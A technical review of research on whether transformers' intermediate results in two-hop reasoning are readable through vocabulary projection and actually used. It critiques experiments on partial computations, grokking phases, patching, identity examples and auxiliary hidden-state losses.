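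In the model trained only on complete examples, b's token ranks about as well at x₁ as at x₂ in most layers. Its rank starts near 25,000, as expected by chance, and improves to below 1,000 at both positions. But the state at x₁ can contain almost no information about b, because causal masking prevents it from depending on x₂, and the random table leaves b almost completely undetermined without x₂. The improvement therefore probably has little to do with b. More likely, the later layers raise the scores of all 50 task tokens above those of the roughly 50,000 tokens that never occur in the data. By this measure, vocabulary projection shows almost nothing about b at x₂, even though nearly identical training produced clear clusters there and states that determined the answer.

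This is a trained example of the unreadable code constructed by hand in the previous section. The evidence is limited because Chang and colleagues report only averages, and a set of mostly excellent ranks with a few terrible ones could also average 746. The similarity to x₁ makes this unlikely, but the proportion of inputs for which b ranked first would show whether it happened.

### Why partial computations make x₂ readable

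A partial computation and a complete example begin with the same two tokens, so under causal masking the model computes the same states at x₂ for both. Training on the partial computation (3, 7) → 20 therefore also adjusts the states at x₂ in the triple (3, 7, 9).

The zero at layer 8 confirms only that training succeeded, because any model that has learned the partial computations must have it. Layers 3 to 7 are more interesting, because b is readable there even though it could have stayed unreadable until layer 8.

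Several factors may explain the early onset. Once a layer has written b in the direction of its token, the residual connection carries it to the output without further computation in later layers. Converting it late would require extra weights, which weight decay discourages. The state at x₂ also has little other use after it has supplied the second lookup.

However, this last reason limits what the result shows about the states the model uses. In the model trained on complete examples, the second lookup took its input from x₂ after layer 2. If the model with partial computations does the same, b becomes perfectly readable at x₂ only just after the second lookup has taken its input. The lookup would then use the state with an average rank of 46, which may or may not read correctly for most inputs. Chang and colleagues report no patching for this model, so we do not know which layer the second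 lookup uses. Patching only the component of the state along b's row of the unembedding matrix would test directly whether the readable part affects the answer.

Readability also did not spread to x₃, the final position, where the second lookup takes place. The best average rank there was 1,678, after layer 3. After layer 6 it was 48,696, so b's token was close to the bottom of the vocabulary for nearly every input. Without the ranks of the other task tokens, we cannot tell whether the model pushed down b in particular or all 50 task tokens. A researcher who looked only at x₃ would have found no sign of b, even though the model had been trained to output it.

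Conditions at x₂ were also unusually favourable. At "Imagine", "John" competes with the next token, "is", but b seems to have had no such competitor at x₂, where the next token is x₃. If training had scored the prediction of x₃, the last state at x₂ in the model trained on complete examples would have ranked the 50 task tokens highest, and b's average rank would have been about 25. It was 2,710, so the loss appears to cover only the tokens after the input.

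### Two changes at once

The two models differ in their function tables as well as in their exposure to partial computations. Chang and colleagues used different random tables for f₁ and f₂ in the model trained only on complete examples, but the same table for both steps in the other model (f₁ = f₂). Either difference could have contributed to alignment.

When both steps use the same table, the partial computations also train the model on the second step. If f₁(3, 7) = 20 and the triple is (3, 7, 9), the second lookup is f₁(20, 9), which is one of the 2,500 partial computations. In that partial computation, the token 20 is written in the input. The model might reuse some of what it learns there if the first lookup leaves a state resembling the input vector for 20 at x₂. With GPT-2's usual tied embeddings, vocabulary projection would also decode such a state as 20.

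Elsewhere, Chang and colleagues treat reusing a function as a separate way to generalise, which they call shared-operator generalisation. They exclude it from their main experiments by making f₁ and f₂ different, but they do not take this precaution for the model with partial computations.

Separating the two influences takes four models:

| | Complete examples only | With partial computations |
|---|---|---|
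| f₁ and f₂ different | b not aligned | not reported |
| f₁ and f₂ the same | not reported | b aligned at x₂ from layer 3 |

With different tables and partial computations, the last state at x₂ must still read as b, because the argument from identical prefixes does not depend on f₂. The result for earlier layers is uncertain. If b again became readable by layer 3, partial computations would be enough to explain the early onset. If b became readable only at the end, the shared table would explain much of the early onset. Training a model with a shared table and only complete examples would test whether reuse can produce alignment when b is never a target. That seems less likely, since a transformer has separate weights in each layer and would have to learn the table twice anyway.

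The comparison would also need several runs with different random seeds. Another variation could replace the target b with a different token, so that every partial computation with the result 20 has the target 33. If partial computations cause the alignment, the state at x₂ should then read as 33. This variation would also separate the effect of the target from the effect of adding 2,500 examples, 750 of which involve pairs missing from the complete examples.

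The missing model with different tables would take little compute to train. Chang and colleagues' data generator produces different tables by default and saves each to its own file, so the partial computations for f₁ are available. The runs should also vary the size of the task, because Chang and colleagues checked clustering with five sizes of token set but report readability only for the set of 50 tokens.

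Chang and colleagues conclude that readability is "orthogonal" to the formation of working states and requires training examples that connect those states to tokens. The evidence for unreadable working states is good, and the confound does not weaken it, because it comes from the model with different tables and no partial computations. Orthogonality is a broader claim because it suggests that the two properties vary independently, and the paper gives neither a clustering gap nor patching results for the readable model. Two models also cannot establish that readability requires partial computations, since other kinds of training might produce it. Both models were examined at a single late point in training, so the comparison does not show whether states become useful before they become readable.

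### When the same result has many states

In the two-hop task, x₂ affects the answer only through b. Chang and colleagues also studied a task in which x₂ has a second route to the answer:

t = f₂(b, x₂, x₃), where b = f₁(x₁, x₂)

They call this path ambiguity. If f₁(3, 7) and f₁(12, 5) both give b = 20, the answers for x₃ = 9 are f₂(20, 7, 9) and f₂(20, 5, 9), which are unrelated entries in a random table. The pairs (3, 7) and (12, 5) are no longer interchangeable, because interchangeable pairs must now share both b and x₂.

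Path ambiguity removes nearly all the evidence that a learner could use. In the two-hop task, each pair has about 35 partners with the same b. With path ambiguity, partners must also have the same x₂. This leaves 34 candidates in the training data, each with a 1 in 50 chance of sharing the pair's b, so a pair has fewer than one partner on average.

Even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 available triples, the model did not generalise fully in the training time that was enough for the two-hop task. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did not do much better. After 36,000 epochs, the 8-layer model reached an accuracy of 0.96 on new triples, but its states did not cluster by b. The largest gap was 0.01 when Chang and colleagues grouped the states by b, and 0.18 when they grouped them by both b and x₂.

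The 0.01 is more informative than the 0.18. States at x₂ start from the embedding of the x₂ token, so inputs with the same x₂ will tend to have similar states there whatever the model does with b. Some of the 0.18 may come from this alone. Comparing only inputs with the same x₂ would show how much b adds.

Chang and colleagues trained models to output b and then t. In the two-hop task, the states at b's position clustered by b, and taking x₂ into account made little difference. With path ambiguity, taking x₂ into account raised the gap in every layer, so the states still depended on x₂ even though the model wrote b out. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has no separate representation of b. But the model has to output t from that position, and t depends on x₂. A state that stored b and x₂ in separate coordinates would show a similar increase.

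Path ambiguity and an unreadable code pose different problems for a researcher. In the two-hop task, where the code is unreadable, all the pairs that give 20 have similar states at x₂. These states do not point towards the token 20, but a single linear map could make them do so for every pair. With path ambiguity, the model may have up to 50 different codes for 20, one for each x₂. A map that works for one value of x₂ might then fail for another, as might a probe trained on only some values. Chang and colleagues infer that vocabulary projection would not reliably identify intermediate results in such a model.

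Even when the gap is near zero, all the states could contain a small component for b that a probe might find, because the gap averages over whole vectors. The architecture does not force the model to mix b with x₂, since a state of length 768 is large enough to represent them separately. The model mixes them because separating them would do little to reduce its loss on the training data.

Patching could distinguish the two cases. Suppose a researcher replaces the state at x₂ for the pair (3, 7) with the state for (12, 5), which has the same b. The answer should stay the same in the two-hop task, whether or not the state is readable, but it should change with path ambiguity, because the second lookup would receive the wrong x₂ along with the right b.

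Adding partial computations to this task's training data would force the last state at x₂ to decode to b, by the same argument from identical prefixes. The model could do this in its upper layers while the second lookup still used an earlier state that mixes b with x₂. Vocabulary projection would then give the right token at x₂, but from a representation the model doesn't use to compute the answer.

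## How readability and use change during training

Researchers who examined models at several stages of training found fairly consistently that, when the training data include partial computations, the intermediate result b becomes readable before the second lookup starts to use it. This often happens long before the model can answer a new two-hop query.

### Early evidence from the logit lens

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained 8-layer transformers on facts about 2,000 invented entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, each leading to a random entity, which makes 40,000 partial computations. A two-hop query consists of an entity and two relations, such as "Imagine, performer, spouse", which are x₁, x₂ and x₃ in the notation used so far.

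The training data contained all 40,000 partial computations. For 95% of them, called in-distribution, the data also contained two-hop queries that use them as steps. The other 5%, called out-of-distribution, appeared only on their own. Queries built from the out-of-distribution computations test whether the model can combine facts that it never had to combine during training.

The model memorised first and generalised much later, a pattern known as grokking. With 7.2 two-hop queries for every in-distribution partial computation, accuracy on the training data passed 99% after about 14,000 steps. Accuracy on new in-distribution queries had not exceeded 9.2% by then, but it became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Accuracy on out-of-distribution queries was still zero after 2 million steps.

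Wang and colleagues applied vocabulary projection at successive checkpoints to 300 training queries from a run with a ratio of 9.0. The state at x₂ after layer 5 had a high mean reciprocal rank for b at every checkpoint, including the one where grokking began. They also replaced this state with one from a query with a different first relation and counted how often the model's top answer changed. It rarely changed at the start of grokking, but by the end the answer depended strongly on the state.

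Throughout, the model answered these 300 queries correctly and b was readable, but the way the model computed the answer changed. Early on, it had apparently memorised a direct link from the three inputs to t. Wang and colleagues conclude that the second lookup, in layers 6 to 8, formed during grokking. They also found b at x₂ for out-of-distribution queries, which the model always failed.

The logit lens had this early success in models whose training included partial computations. These share a prefix with two-hop queries, so the models were trained to output b at x₂. The result therefore does not show that two-hop training alone produces readable states.

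In one variant, each entity has two tokens, like a first name and a surname, which separates what the two kinds of training require. In a partial computation, the model has to output only b's first token at x₂, because the second comes one position later. But the second lookup depends on exactly which entity b is, and up to 40 entities shared a first token. During grokking, a probe for b's second token at x₂ became more accurate until it was perfect. The state was therefore acquiring information that the second lookup needed but the output at x₂ did not.

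### Three phases

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, repeated this design with finer control over the queries. They used 2,000 entities, 200 relations, 38,000 in-distribution and 2,000 out-of-distribution partial computations, and 273,600 two-hop training queries. Their 8-layer model went through three phases:

- In Phase I, it memorised the training data and failed nearly all new two-hop queries.
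- In Phase II, it learned to answer new queries with two in-distribution steps.
- In Phase III, it also learned to answer queries with an out-of-distribution first step and an in-distribution second step.

It never learned to answer queries with an out-of-distribution second step.

Ye and colleagues designed cross-query patching, a stricter form of patching, to test whether a state affects the answer by carrying b. Suppose the donor query is "Imagine, performer, spouse" and the recipient is "Born in the U.S.A., performer, birthplace". The researcher copies the donor's state at "performer" into the recipient. If that state represents John Lennon in a form that the second lookup can use, the answer should change from Long Branch, where Bruce Springsteen was born, to Liverpool. Liverpool answers neither original query, and only an exact match counts as a success.

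In Phases II and III, the patch worked mainly at x₂ in the middle layers. In Phase I, it almost never worked at any layer or position. Ye and colleagues then took the state at x₂ after layer 5 and measured how often b came first under vocabulary projection. They also used a "full-run" method, which inserts the state into a random query, lets the remaining layers process it and only then decodes it. These are the success rates in per cent:

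| Source of b and decoding method | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, direct projection | 92.1 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| Out-of-distribution, direct projection | 67.7 | 81.3 | 99.8 |
| In-distribution, full run | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Out-of-distribution, full run | 83.7 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

In Phase I, b was readable for 92.1% of in-distribution pairs, although the model could not yet combine two facts. Inferring two-step reasoning from a readable b would have been wrong for nearly every new query.

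The failed patches in Phase I do not show what was wrong with the states. To produce "Liverpool", the model needs both a usable representation of John Lennon and a working second lookup. If that lookup had not yet formed, the patch would have failed whatever the state contained.

Phase II provides a better test, because by then the second lookup worked for in-distribution pairs. Queries with an out-of-distribution first step still failed, even though the model had mastered the kind of second step they required. For this phase, Ye and colleagues report "no significant difference" in decoding success between the two sources of b. That is inconsistent with their rates for direct projection, which are 98.8% and 81.3%. They do not give the number of examples, but with only 200 in each group, a difference of 17.5 points would be about six standard errors.

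The gap nearly disappears only with the full-run method (99.9% against 98.6%), which does not test whether a state reads as b after layer 5. Partial computations train layers 6 to 8 to turn whatever is at x₂ into b's token, so a state that does not read as b after layer 5 can still succeed on a full run. The difference between 81.3% and 98.6% suggests that about one in six out-of-distribution states contained b in a form that layers 6 to 8 still had to convert.

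Out-of-distribution states became more readable at about the time they became usable, so readability and use were related. But a readable b was not enough for a trained second lookup. If it had been, the model should have answered about 81% of these queries in Phase II, and it failed them.

The later phases also show that the state used by the second lookup can itself be readable, which the experiment by Chang and colleagues left open. In these phases, the state after layer 5 was readable in 99.9% of cases and also worked when patched into other queries. However, the patch cannot show that the readable component is the part that matters.

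### Readable but scattered

States with the same b can all project to b and still have little in common. Suppose each state at x₂ is the sum u + v, where u has length 1 and points along b's row of the unembedding matrix, and v has length 3 and a random direction for each pair (x₁, x₂). Random vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so two states with the same b have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If all rows have length 1, b's score is about 1, while v gives other tokens scores of around 3/√768, or 0.11. Among 2,200 tokens, hardly any would score above 0.4, so b would rank first every time.

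Vocabulary projection extracts only the small shared component. The second lookup receives the whole state, so it must process a different vector for every pair unless its weights remove v.

Ye and colleagues found a pattern like this in a two-dimensional plot of the states for one entity. The states were scattered in Phase I, the in-distribution states formed a tight cluster in Phase II, and the out-of-distribution states joined that cluster in Phase III. To measure this over all entities, they averaged the in-distribution states for each b and computed two scores. ID Cohesion is the average cosine similarity between the in-distribution states and their mean, and OOD Alignment is the average cosine similarity between the out-of-distribution states and the same mean. ID Cohesion rose along with accuracy on in-distribution queries, and OOD Alignment rose later, along with accuracy on queries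 with an out-of-distribution first step.

Chang and colleagues' cosine gap compares states with different intermediate results, but neither of these scores does, so both would rise if all states moved closer together, whatever their b. ID Cohesion also has a floor above zero because each state contributes to the mean. With 19 states per entity, the average here, states at right angles to one another would score 1/√19, or 0.23.

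Patching gives firmer evidence that states with the same b became interchangeable. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, which used data of the same size, replaced the state at x₂ after layer 5 with one from a different pair that has the same b. If the second lookup depends only on b, the model should still give the original answer. Early in training, the replacement usually changed the answer. Replacements from in-distribution pairs began to preserve the answer when the model began to answer new in-distribution queries. Replacements from out-of-distribution pairs began to preserve it later, when the model began to answer queries with an out-of-distribution first step.

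Clustering does not guarantee a correct answer either. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model, on the same task, ID Cohesion levelled off early, but accuracy on in-distribution queries rose gradually. They conclude that the larger model formed consistent states first and then took longer to learn the second lookup.

### What the upper layers learn from partial computations

A model can fail to use readable states because partial computations and two-hop queries train its upper layers to do different things. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* traced this difference in an 8-layer model. By layer 5, b had a high probability at x₂, but the probability of the answer at x₃ started to rise only after that layer.

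The paper then fitted a linear map from the state after layer 5 to the last hidden state at the same position. For partial computations, the map was almost exact. The result was already present by layer 5, and the later layers did little more than convert it for output. For two-hop queries, the same test at x₃ gave a much worse fit.

The authors interpret the poor fit as a sign that the upper layers perform non-linear operations on two-hop queries. A simpler cause is possible. If b is still at x₂ after layer 5, the state at x₃ lacks information that the answer depends on, so no linear or non-linear map from that state alone could predict the answer.

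Their masking experiment tests directly where the information travels. They blocked attention between two positions in three consecutive layers at a time:

| Task | Blocked attention | In the lower layers | In layers 6–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial computation | from the relation to the entity | accuracy falls sharply | small effect |
| Two-hop query | from x₃ to x₂ | almost no effect | accuracy falls to nearly zero |

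A partial computation is therefore finished in the lower layers. It trains the upper layers to turn b into b's token at x₂, which makes b readable there. Only two-hop queries train them to fetch b from x₂ and look up a second fact at x₃. In Phase I, the model has learned to output b but has not learned a general way to use it.

The same division explains why queries with an out-of-distribution second step always fail. Suppose "John Lennon, spouse" is out-of-distribution. The model has learned this fact with "John Lennon" as an input token, and the lower layers look it up. In the song question, John Lennon only becomes available at x₂ around layer 5, and the layers above that have never had to store his spouse. A readout at "performer" will correctly give John Lennon, but the final answer will still be wrong. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found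 this in their own 8-layer model. It recovered b on out-of-distribution queries but failed the second step however long they trained it.

If this explanation is right, training only the upper layers should fix the problem. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* fed layer 6 the states that represent an entity and a relation after layer 5, and trained layers 6 to 8 to output the result for the out-of-distribution facts. These extra examples included no two-hop queries, yet accuracy on two-hop queries with an out-of-distribution second step rose substantially, which means the first lookup was already supplying a usable b.

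The network also represents a readable b differently from a b that appears in the input text. In the standard model, the state at x₂ after layer 4 had a cosine similarity of 0.35 with the embedding of b, far above the typical value of about 0.04 for random vectors of that dimension. But the state after layer 5 had a similarity of −0.003 with the state after layer 1 when b is an input token. For the purpose of reusing the lower layers, then, this model does not fit Biran and colleagues' hypothesis that the first lookup produces something like the name in the text.

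When the researchers made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, the second similarity rose to 0.81. The model could then look up the second fact with the same weights it used for the first, and it began to answer queries whose second step was out of distribution.

Sharing weights doesn't always make the two formats match. *DiscoLoop* (2026) studied looped transformers, which pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. After the first pass, b could often be decoded, but its representation was poorly aligned with the embedding that the next pass would normally receive. Decoding b and inserting its embedding, without further training, nearly closed the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, so the format mismatch had caused most of that gap.

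### How general the order is

Readability also takes time to develop. After 3,000 training steps, the model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* already gave memorised answers, but b was not yet clear at x₂. Kohli and colleagues likewise could not reliably decode b during memorisation in a model that applies its layers twice. These results seem to conflict with the 92.1% that Ye and colleagues report for Phase I. Ye and colleagues do not give the training step of the checkpoint they used, and the most likely explanation is that it came from later in the memorisation phase.

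In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give approximate times for the sequence in a transformer with shared weights. The model had fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. It took another 200,000 steps to recover b consistently on out-of-distribution queries, and its use of b to find the answer stabilised only after a million steps.

In one variant, He and colleagues added two-hop queries that used each out-of-distribution fact as the second step but never as the first. The model answered new queries accurately, but b never became readable in the middle layers. They call this "fake grokking" because they define the reasoning circuit by the explicit recovery of b. The readout alone does not justify that name, since b could have been present in a form the readout missed. A second experiment gives better evidence, because these models memorised new facts but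 did not learn to combine them with old ones. Patching would show whether the models used some representation of b on the original queries.

Evidence from ordinary pretraining is less direct. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B a list of six entities, each with a task, and asked for one entity's task. They trained probes to predict the right task from the hidden states. At step 1,000, the probe was right on 75 of the model's 330 errors, or 23%, compared with 17% for guessing among the six. At step 143,000, it was right on 225 of 272, or 83%. The model made fewer errors later in training, but the right answer could be decoded in a larger share of them.

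At step 8,000 in this experiment, pushing the hidden state towards the probe's answer corrected only 56 of 298 errors, while pushing it towards the true answer corrected 239. The model already responded to the right direction, but the probe often supplied the wrong one. A poor decoder can therefore make a model look unresponsive. The experiment concerns probes and final answers, so it does not measure how well an intermediate result aligns with the vocabulary.

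Probes can also succeed before training begins. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find a given digit of a number in a given base. The natural method computes a quotient as an intermediate step, and linear probes decoded that quotient well at the position that holds the requested digit's place. Patching the attention from that position to the output changed the answer only when the donor had a different digit place, not when it had a different number or base, so this route did not carry the quotient. Probes also decoded intermediate values in untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well. A probe's success early in training may therefore reflect how a random network mixes its inputs. Vocabulary projection is less exposed to this problem, because a random unembedding matrix would rank b first only by chance.

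### When readability disappears

Ye and colleagues also removed partial computations for in-distribution pairs from the training data but kept the two-hop queries that use those pairs. They then tested whether the model could output b for the pairs whose partial computations it had not seen. The effect depended on how many partial computations they left in the data.

| Partial computations in training | New in-distribution two-hop queries | Output of b for unseen pairs |
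|---|---|---|
| All except some in-distribution ones | learned | recovered, as two-hop accuracy rose |
| Only the 2,000 out-of-distribution ones | learned | partly recovered early, then lost |
| None | learned, but later than with in-distribution ones | not tested |

The last row shows that a model can learn to combine two steps without ever having to output b. In the first row, the model learned from two-hop queries that an unseen pair has the same intermediate result as other pairs. As the states of these pairs became more similar, the partial computations that remained for the other pairs also produced the token for the unseen pair.

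The second row has far fewer examples. On average, only one remaining partial computation leads to each entity, compared with about 20 in the full data. Because the results of these computations are random, roughly 37% of the entities (about 740) would have none. The model at first produced b correctly for some unseen pairs, but this accuracy then fell while accuracy on two-hop queries kept rising.

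The main experiment of Ye and colleagues is evidence against their inference that the model "prefers" representations that cannot be decoded. Even with all partial computations in the training data, the state after layer 5 could have used an unreadable code. But it ended up readable in nearly every case, and the model used it successfully. If unreadable codes had an advantage for the second lookup, they should have appeared in this experiment.

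A more modest explanation is that training does not preserve readability where the loss does not reward it. In the second row, only 2,000 of 275,600 training examples, or 0.7%, train the model to output an intermediate result. Training on the two-hop queries keeps changing the states at x₂ for the other pairs, and the loss does not penalise a wrong token there. The early alignment may have gradually disappeared as a result.

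The experiment also measures the model's output at x₂, which is the readout at the last layer. Ye and colleagues do not report projections from layer 5 for this model, so the state that the second lookup uses could have remained readable there while the later layers stopped carrying b to the output.

With the same training data, the model failed queries with an out-of-distribution first step throughout training, which suggests that it ended up with two separate codes for b. It learned to output b for the 2,000 out-of-distribution pairs and to use b for the 38,000 in-distribution pairs, but neither ability carried over to the other group. The model may have memorised the 2,000 partial computations as isolated facts, which would have taken little capacity because there were so few.

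These experiments do not show how much data is needed for alignment to become stable. Ye and colleagues do not say how many partial computations they removed in the first row, and the second row changes both the total number of partial computations and their coverage of entities. Training with exactly one, two, five or ten partial computations per entity would separate the effects of number and coverage, especially with readouts from layer 5 at every checkpoint.

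Another useful experiment would remove every partial computation that leads to certain entities and keep the rest. In the first row, the model had probably learned to output most of the missing results from other pairs, so its success shows that alignment spreads between pairs with the same b. The new experiment would test whether alignment also spreads to an entity that the model has never had to output as the result of a first step. If it doesn't, partial computations must cover every intermediate result that a researcher hopes to read.

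## Training that ties a hidden state to a token: identity examples and auxiliary losses

In the experiments so far, readable intermediate results were a by-product of the training data. Some researchers have tried to align hidden states with tokens deliberately, using either examples that map a token to itself or an extra loss that pulls a chosen hidden state towards a token. These attempts can show whether later layers use the readable part of a state after training has created it.

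Training a hidden state to be readable as a token does not guarantee that later layers will use the readable part. In the earlier example with four coordinates, P's score depends on coordinate 1 and Q's on coordinate 2. The states (1, 0, 1, 0) for P and (0, 1, 0, 1) for Q would both do well on an auxiliary loss for predicting the right token at a middle layer. Each state holds a readable copy of the intermediate result in coordinates 1 and 2 and an unreadable copy in coordinates 3 and 4. If the value matrix uses only coordinates 3 and 4, the second lookup depends on the unreadable copy, and deleting the readable copy would not change any answer.

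### Output alignment and input alignment

Vocabulary projection tests whether a hidden state aligns with a token's output vector (its row of the unembedding matrix). A state could instead resemble the token's input vector (its embedding) or the state the model forms at the same layer after reading the token. If the embeddings are tied, the input and output vectors are identical.

Composition needs a different kind of alignment depending on how the model learned the second lookup. If training includes two-hop examples, the upper layers can learn to take b from whatever code the first lookup produces. But if the model learned Yoko Ono's marriage only from text that contains the name "John Lennon", the first lookup has to produce a state similar to the one the name produces, not just one that reads as "John". This would explain why sharing weights between the lower and upper layers helped in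 *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*.

### Examples that map a token to itself

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small transformers on single steps and tested them on two-hop queries in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. For the song question, the training data would include "Imagine, performer" with the target John Lennon and "John Lennon, spouse" with the target Yoko Ono, but no query that combines the two relations. John Lennon is the output of the first fact and the input of the second, but unless the embeddings are tied, nothing in these data links his output vector to his input vector.

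To test whether a GPT-2 model treated the hidden state at "performer" as equivalent to "John Lennon", the researchers took that state from various layers and put it in place of "John Lennon" in "John Lennon, spouse". If the two were equivalent, the model should still have answered "Yoko Ono", but it never did on the out-of-distribution queries. The change of position may have contributed, because the state moved from the second position in one sequence to the first in another.

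To fix this, they added identity examples, in which the input is the token b alone and the target is also b. Every architecture they tried then answered some two-hop queries correctly. The number answered correctly depended on the number of first relations, C, which they call complexity. With C = 1, transformers in the style of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma had almost perfect accuracy. Accuracy fell steadily as C rose to 9, and standard GPT-2 followed the same pattern.

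Lin and colleagues also kept correct identity examples for only some of the intermediate results, masking the others or giving them wrong labels. Two-hop accuracy closely followed the proportion they kept. The benefit seems not to spread from one intermediate result to another, so each probably needs its own identity examples.

### Correct answers without the intermediate step

A model trained this way can answer correctly without computing b first. Lin and colleagues demonstrate this with a simplified model that adds the input vectors of all the tokens and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. Each token therefore contributes a fixed row of scores, and the prediction is the highest total. With two subjects (a₁ and a₂), two intermediate results (b₁ and b₂) and two answers (c₁ and c₂), a solution could contain these rows:

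| Input token | Score for b₁ | b₂ | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b₁ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| first relation, r₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| second relation, r₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The rows for a₂ and b₂ mirror those for a₁ and b₁. The table fits all the training data:

- b₁ alone gives b₁.
- a₁ with r₁ gives (2, 1, 0.5, 0), so b₁ wins.
- b₁ with r₂ gives (2, 0, 3, 2), so c₁ wins.

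The untrained query (a₁, r₁, r₂) gives (2, 1, 2.5, 2), so the model correctly answers c₁. It does so because a₁ itself adds 0.5 to the score of c₁. The hidden state after (a₁, r₁) reads perfectly as b₁, but that b₁ has no role in the two-hop answer.

The 0.5 arises because gradient descent in Lin and colleagues' model favours solutions with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values). This tends to keep the rank, or number of independent rows, low. Here the row for a₁ is half the row for b₁, so the four entity rows have rank 2. If a₁ had the row (1, 0, 0, 0) and a₂ its mirror image, the model would still fit the training data, but the rank would be 4.

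Without identity examples, this preference cannot help. If we exchange a₁ with a₂ everywhere, and b₁ with b₂ only where they are outputs, the set of one-step facts stays the same. The data therefore give no reason to connect a₁ with c₁ rather than c₂. The identity example b₁ → b₁ breaks this symmetry because it connects b₁ as an input with b₁ as an output.

For C = 1, Lin and colleagues prove that the solution favoured by gradient descent answers every two-hop query correctly when training includes identity examples, provided there are enough entities. Without identity examples, it answers every two-hop query incorrectly. The proof relies on separate input and output vectors. Tied embeddings would already give b₁ a positive score on its own token, so the proof of failure does not carry over directly to models with tied embeddings.

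Standard GPT-2 produced similar patterns of scores, and its accuracy fell at a similar rate when C increased. This suggests that it also relied on a direct association between subject and answer, which is harder to use with more relations because each subject then has several possible answers. The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned them on single steps and then left the first relation out of the prompt, as in "the novel was born in the city of". This made the two-hop answer more probable for questions that the models had learned to answer correctly. However, a model could infer the missing relation, "author", and still take two steps.

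Stronger regularisation, through small initial weights or more weight decay, restored much of the accuracy at high complexity. In a two-dimensional plot of these models' hidden states, the states after (a, r₁) moved close to the states after b alone, which did not happen in standard GPT-2. Identity examples can therefore produce correct answers without input alignment, although accuracy on harder tasks rose along with alignment.

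### The theory of identity examples and its limits

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) explain the effect as a form of analogy. They study whether a model that learns that entities a and a′ share one property, and that a′ has a second property, will also attribute the second property to a. Their model is a single block with trainable attention, a value matrix V and a linear layer, and each input token has a random vector orthogonal to all the others. They prove that joint training can reach zero error on this conclusion, even though the model isn't trained on it. After the attention stage, the vectors Va and Va′ of two entities that share a property have a cosine similarity close to 1, so whatever the model learns about a′ also applies to a.

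A two-hop question fits this scheme if we count identity as a property. "Imagine" leads to the output John Lennon through "performer", and "John Lennon" leads to the same output through identity. Training makes the representations of the two inputs similar, so the spouse learned for John Lennon transfers to the song. As in Lin and colleagues' simplified model, the subject's representation comes to resemble that of the intermediate result, and the model never computes the intermediate result and then looks up a second fact.

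In this theory, analogy works if the model learns the shared property before the additional one. A model that learns them in the reverse order fits all the training data but still fails on the conclusion. If this carries over to two-hop questions, identity examples would have to come before or alongside the second-step facts.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found a case in which identity examples did not help. They trained an 8-layer GPT-2 model on a network of 200 entities and 20 relations. The training data included identity examples and every one-step fact, but no two-hop queries. Training accuracy was almost perfect, but accuracy on two-hop queries stayed at zero.

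This does not contradict Lin and colleagues, because a direct association between subject and answer is less useful in Venuto and Venuto's task. Lin and colleagues used a single second relation and at most nine first relations, and each entity had only one role, as a subject, an intermediate result or an answer. In Venuto and Venuto's network, the same entity can have all three roles, and any of the 20 relations can come first or second, so each subject can appear with up to 400 combinations of relations. An association from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono is useful if the second relation is always "spouse", but it gives the wrong answer if the question is about the performer's birthplace.

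Venuto and Venuto succeeded with a different change to the data. They repeated each fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, so that "John Lennon, spouse" became "placeholder, John Lennon, spouse". This puts the name in the second position, where a two-hop query has its first relation and where the model holds b after the first lookup. They also restored two-hop queries for the in-distribution facts to the training data. The model then learned to answer two-hop queries that combine out-of-distribution facts, with complete accuracy on the small network. Without two-hop queries in training, it failed on both kinds of fact. It also failed on out-of-distribution queries if only the out-of-distribution facts had the placeholder format. These results fit the idea that the second lookup needs b in the form of an input, but Venuto and Venuto measured accuracy, not the hidden states.

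### A loss on the hidden state

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tried to impose alignment directly while fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct. They invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The model learned all the single facts, but it saw two-hop questions and answers for only 450 of the chains. They used the other 243 to test whether it could combine facts without writing out the intermediate step.

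They added a loss on one hidden state h, the output of block 10 of 32 at the last token of the phrase that describes b. In the song question, this would be "gine", the last token of "Imagine". The total loss was

L = L_LM + c · L_aux

where L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss. They tried two versions of the auxiliary loss:

- The logit-lens loss is L_aux = CE(b, W_U · RMSNorm(h)). CE is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that vocabulary projection gives to b. The best weight was c = 0.01.
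- The embed-lens loss is L_aux = −cos(e_b, h), where e_b is the input vector of b. The best weight was c = 0.1.

On the training questions, the auxiliary loss fell to zero. (This implies that the embed-lens loss is 1 − cos, since the minimum of −cos is −1.) On the held-out questions, recovery of b stayed close to chance by both measures, with a cross-entropy of about 10 (a probability of about 1 in 22,000) and a cosine similarity of about 0.2. Neither loss improved two-hop accuracy.

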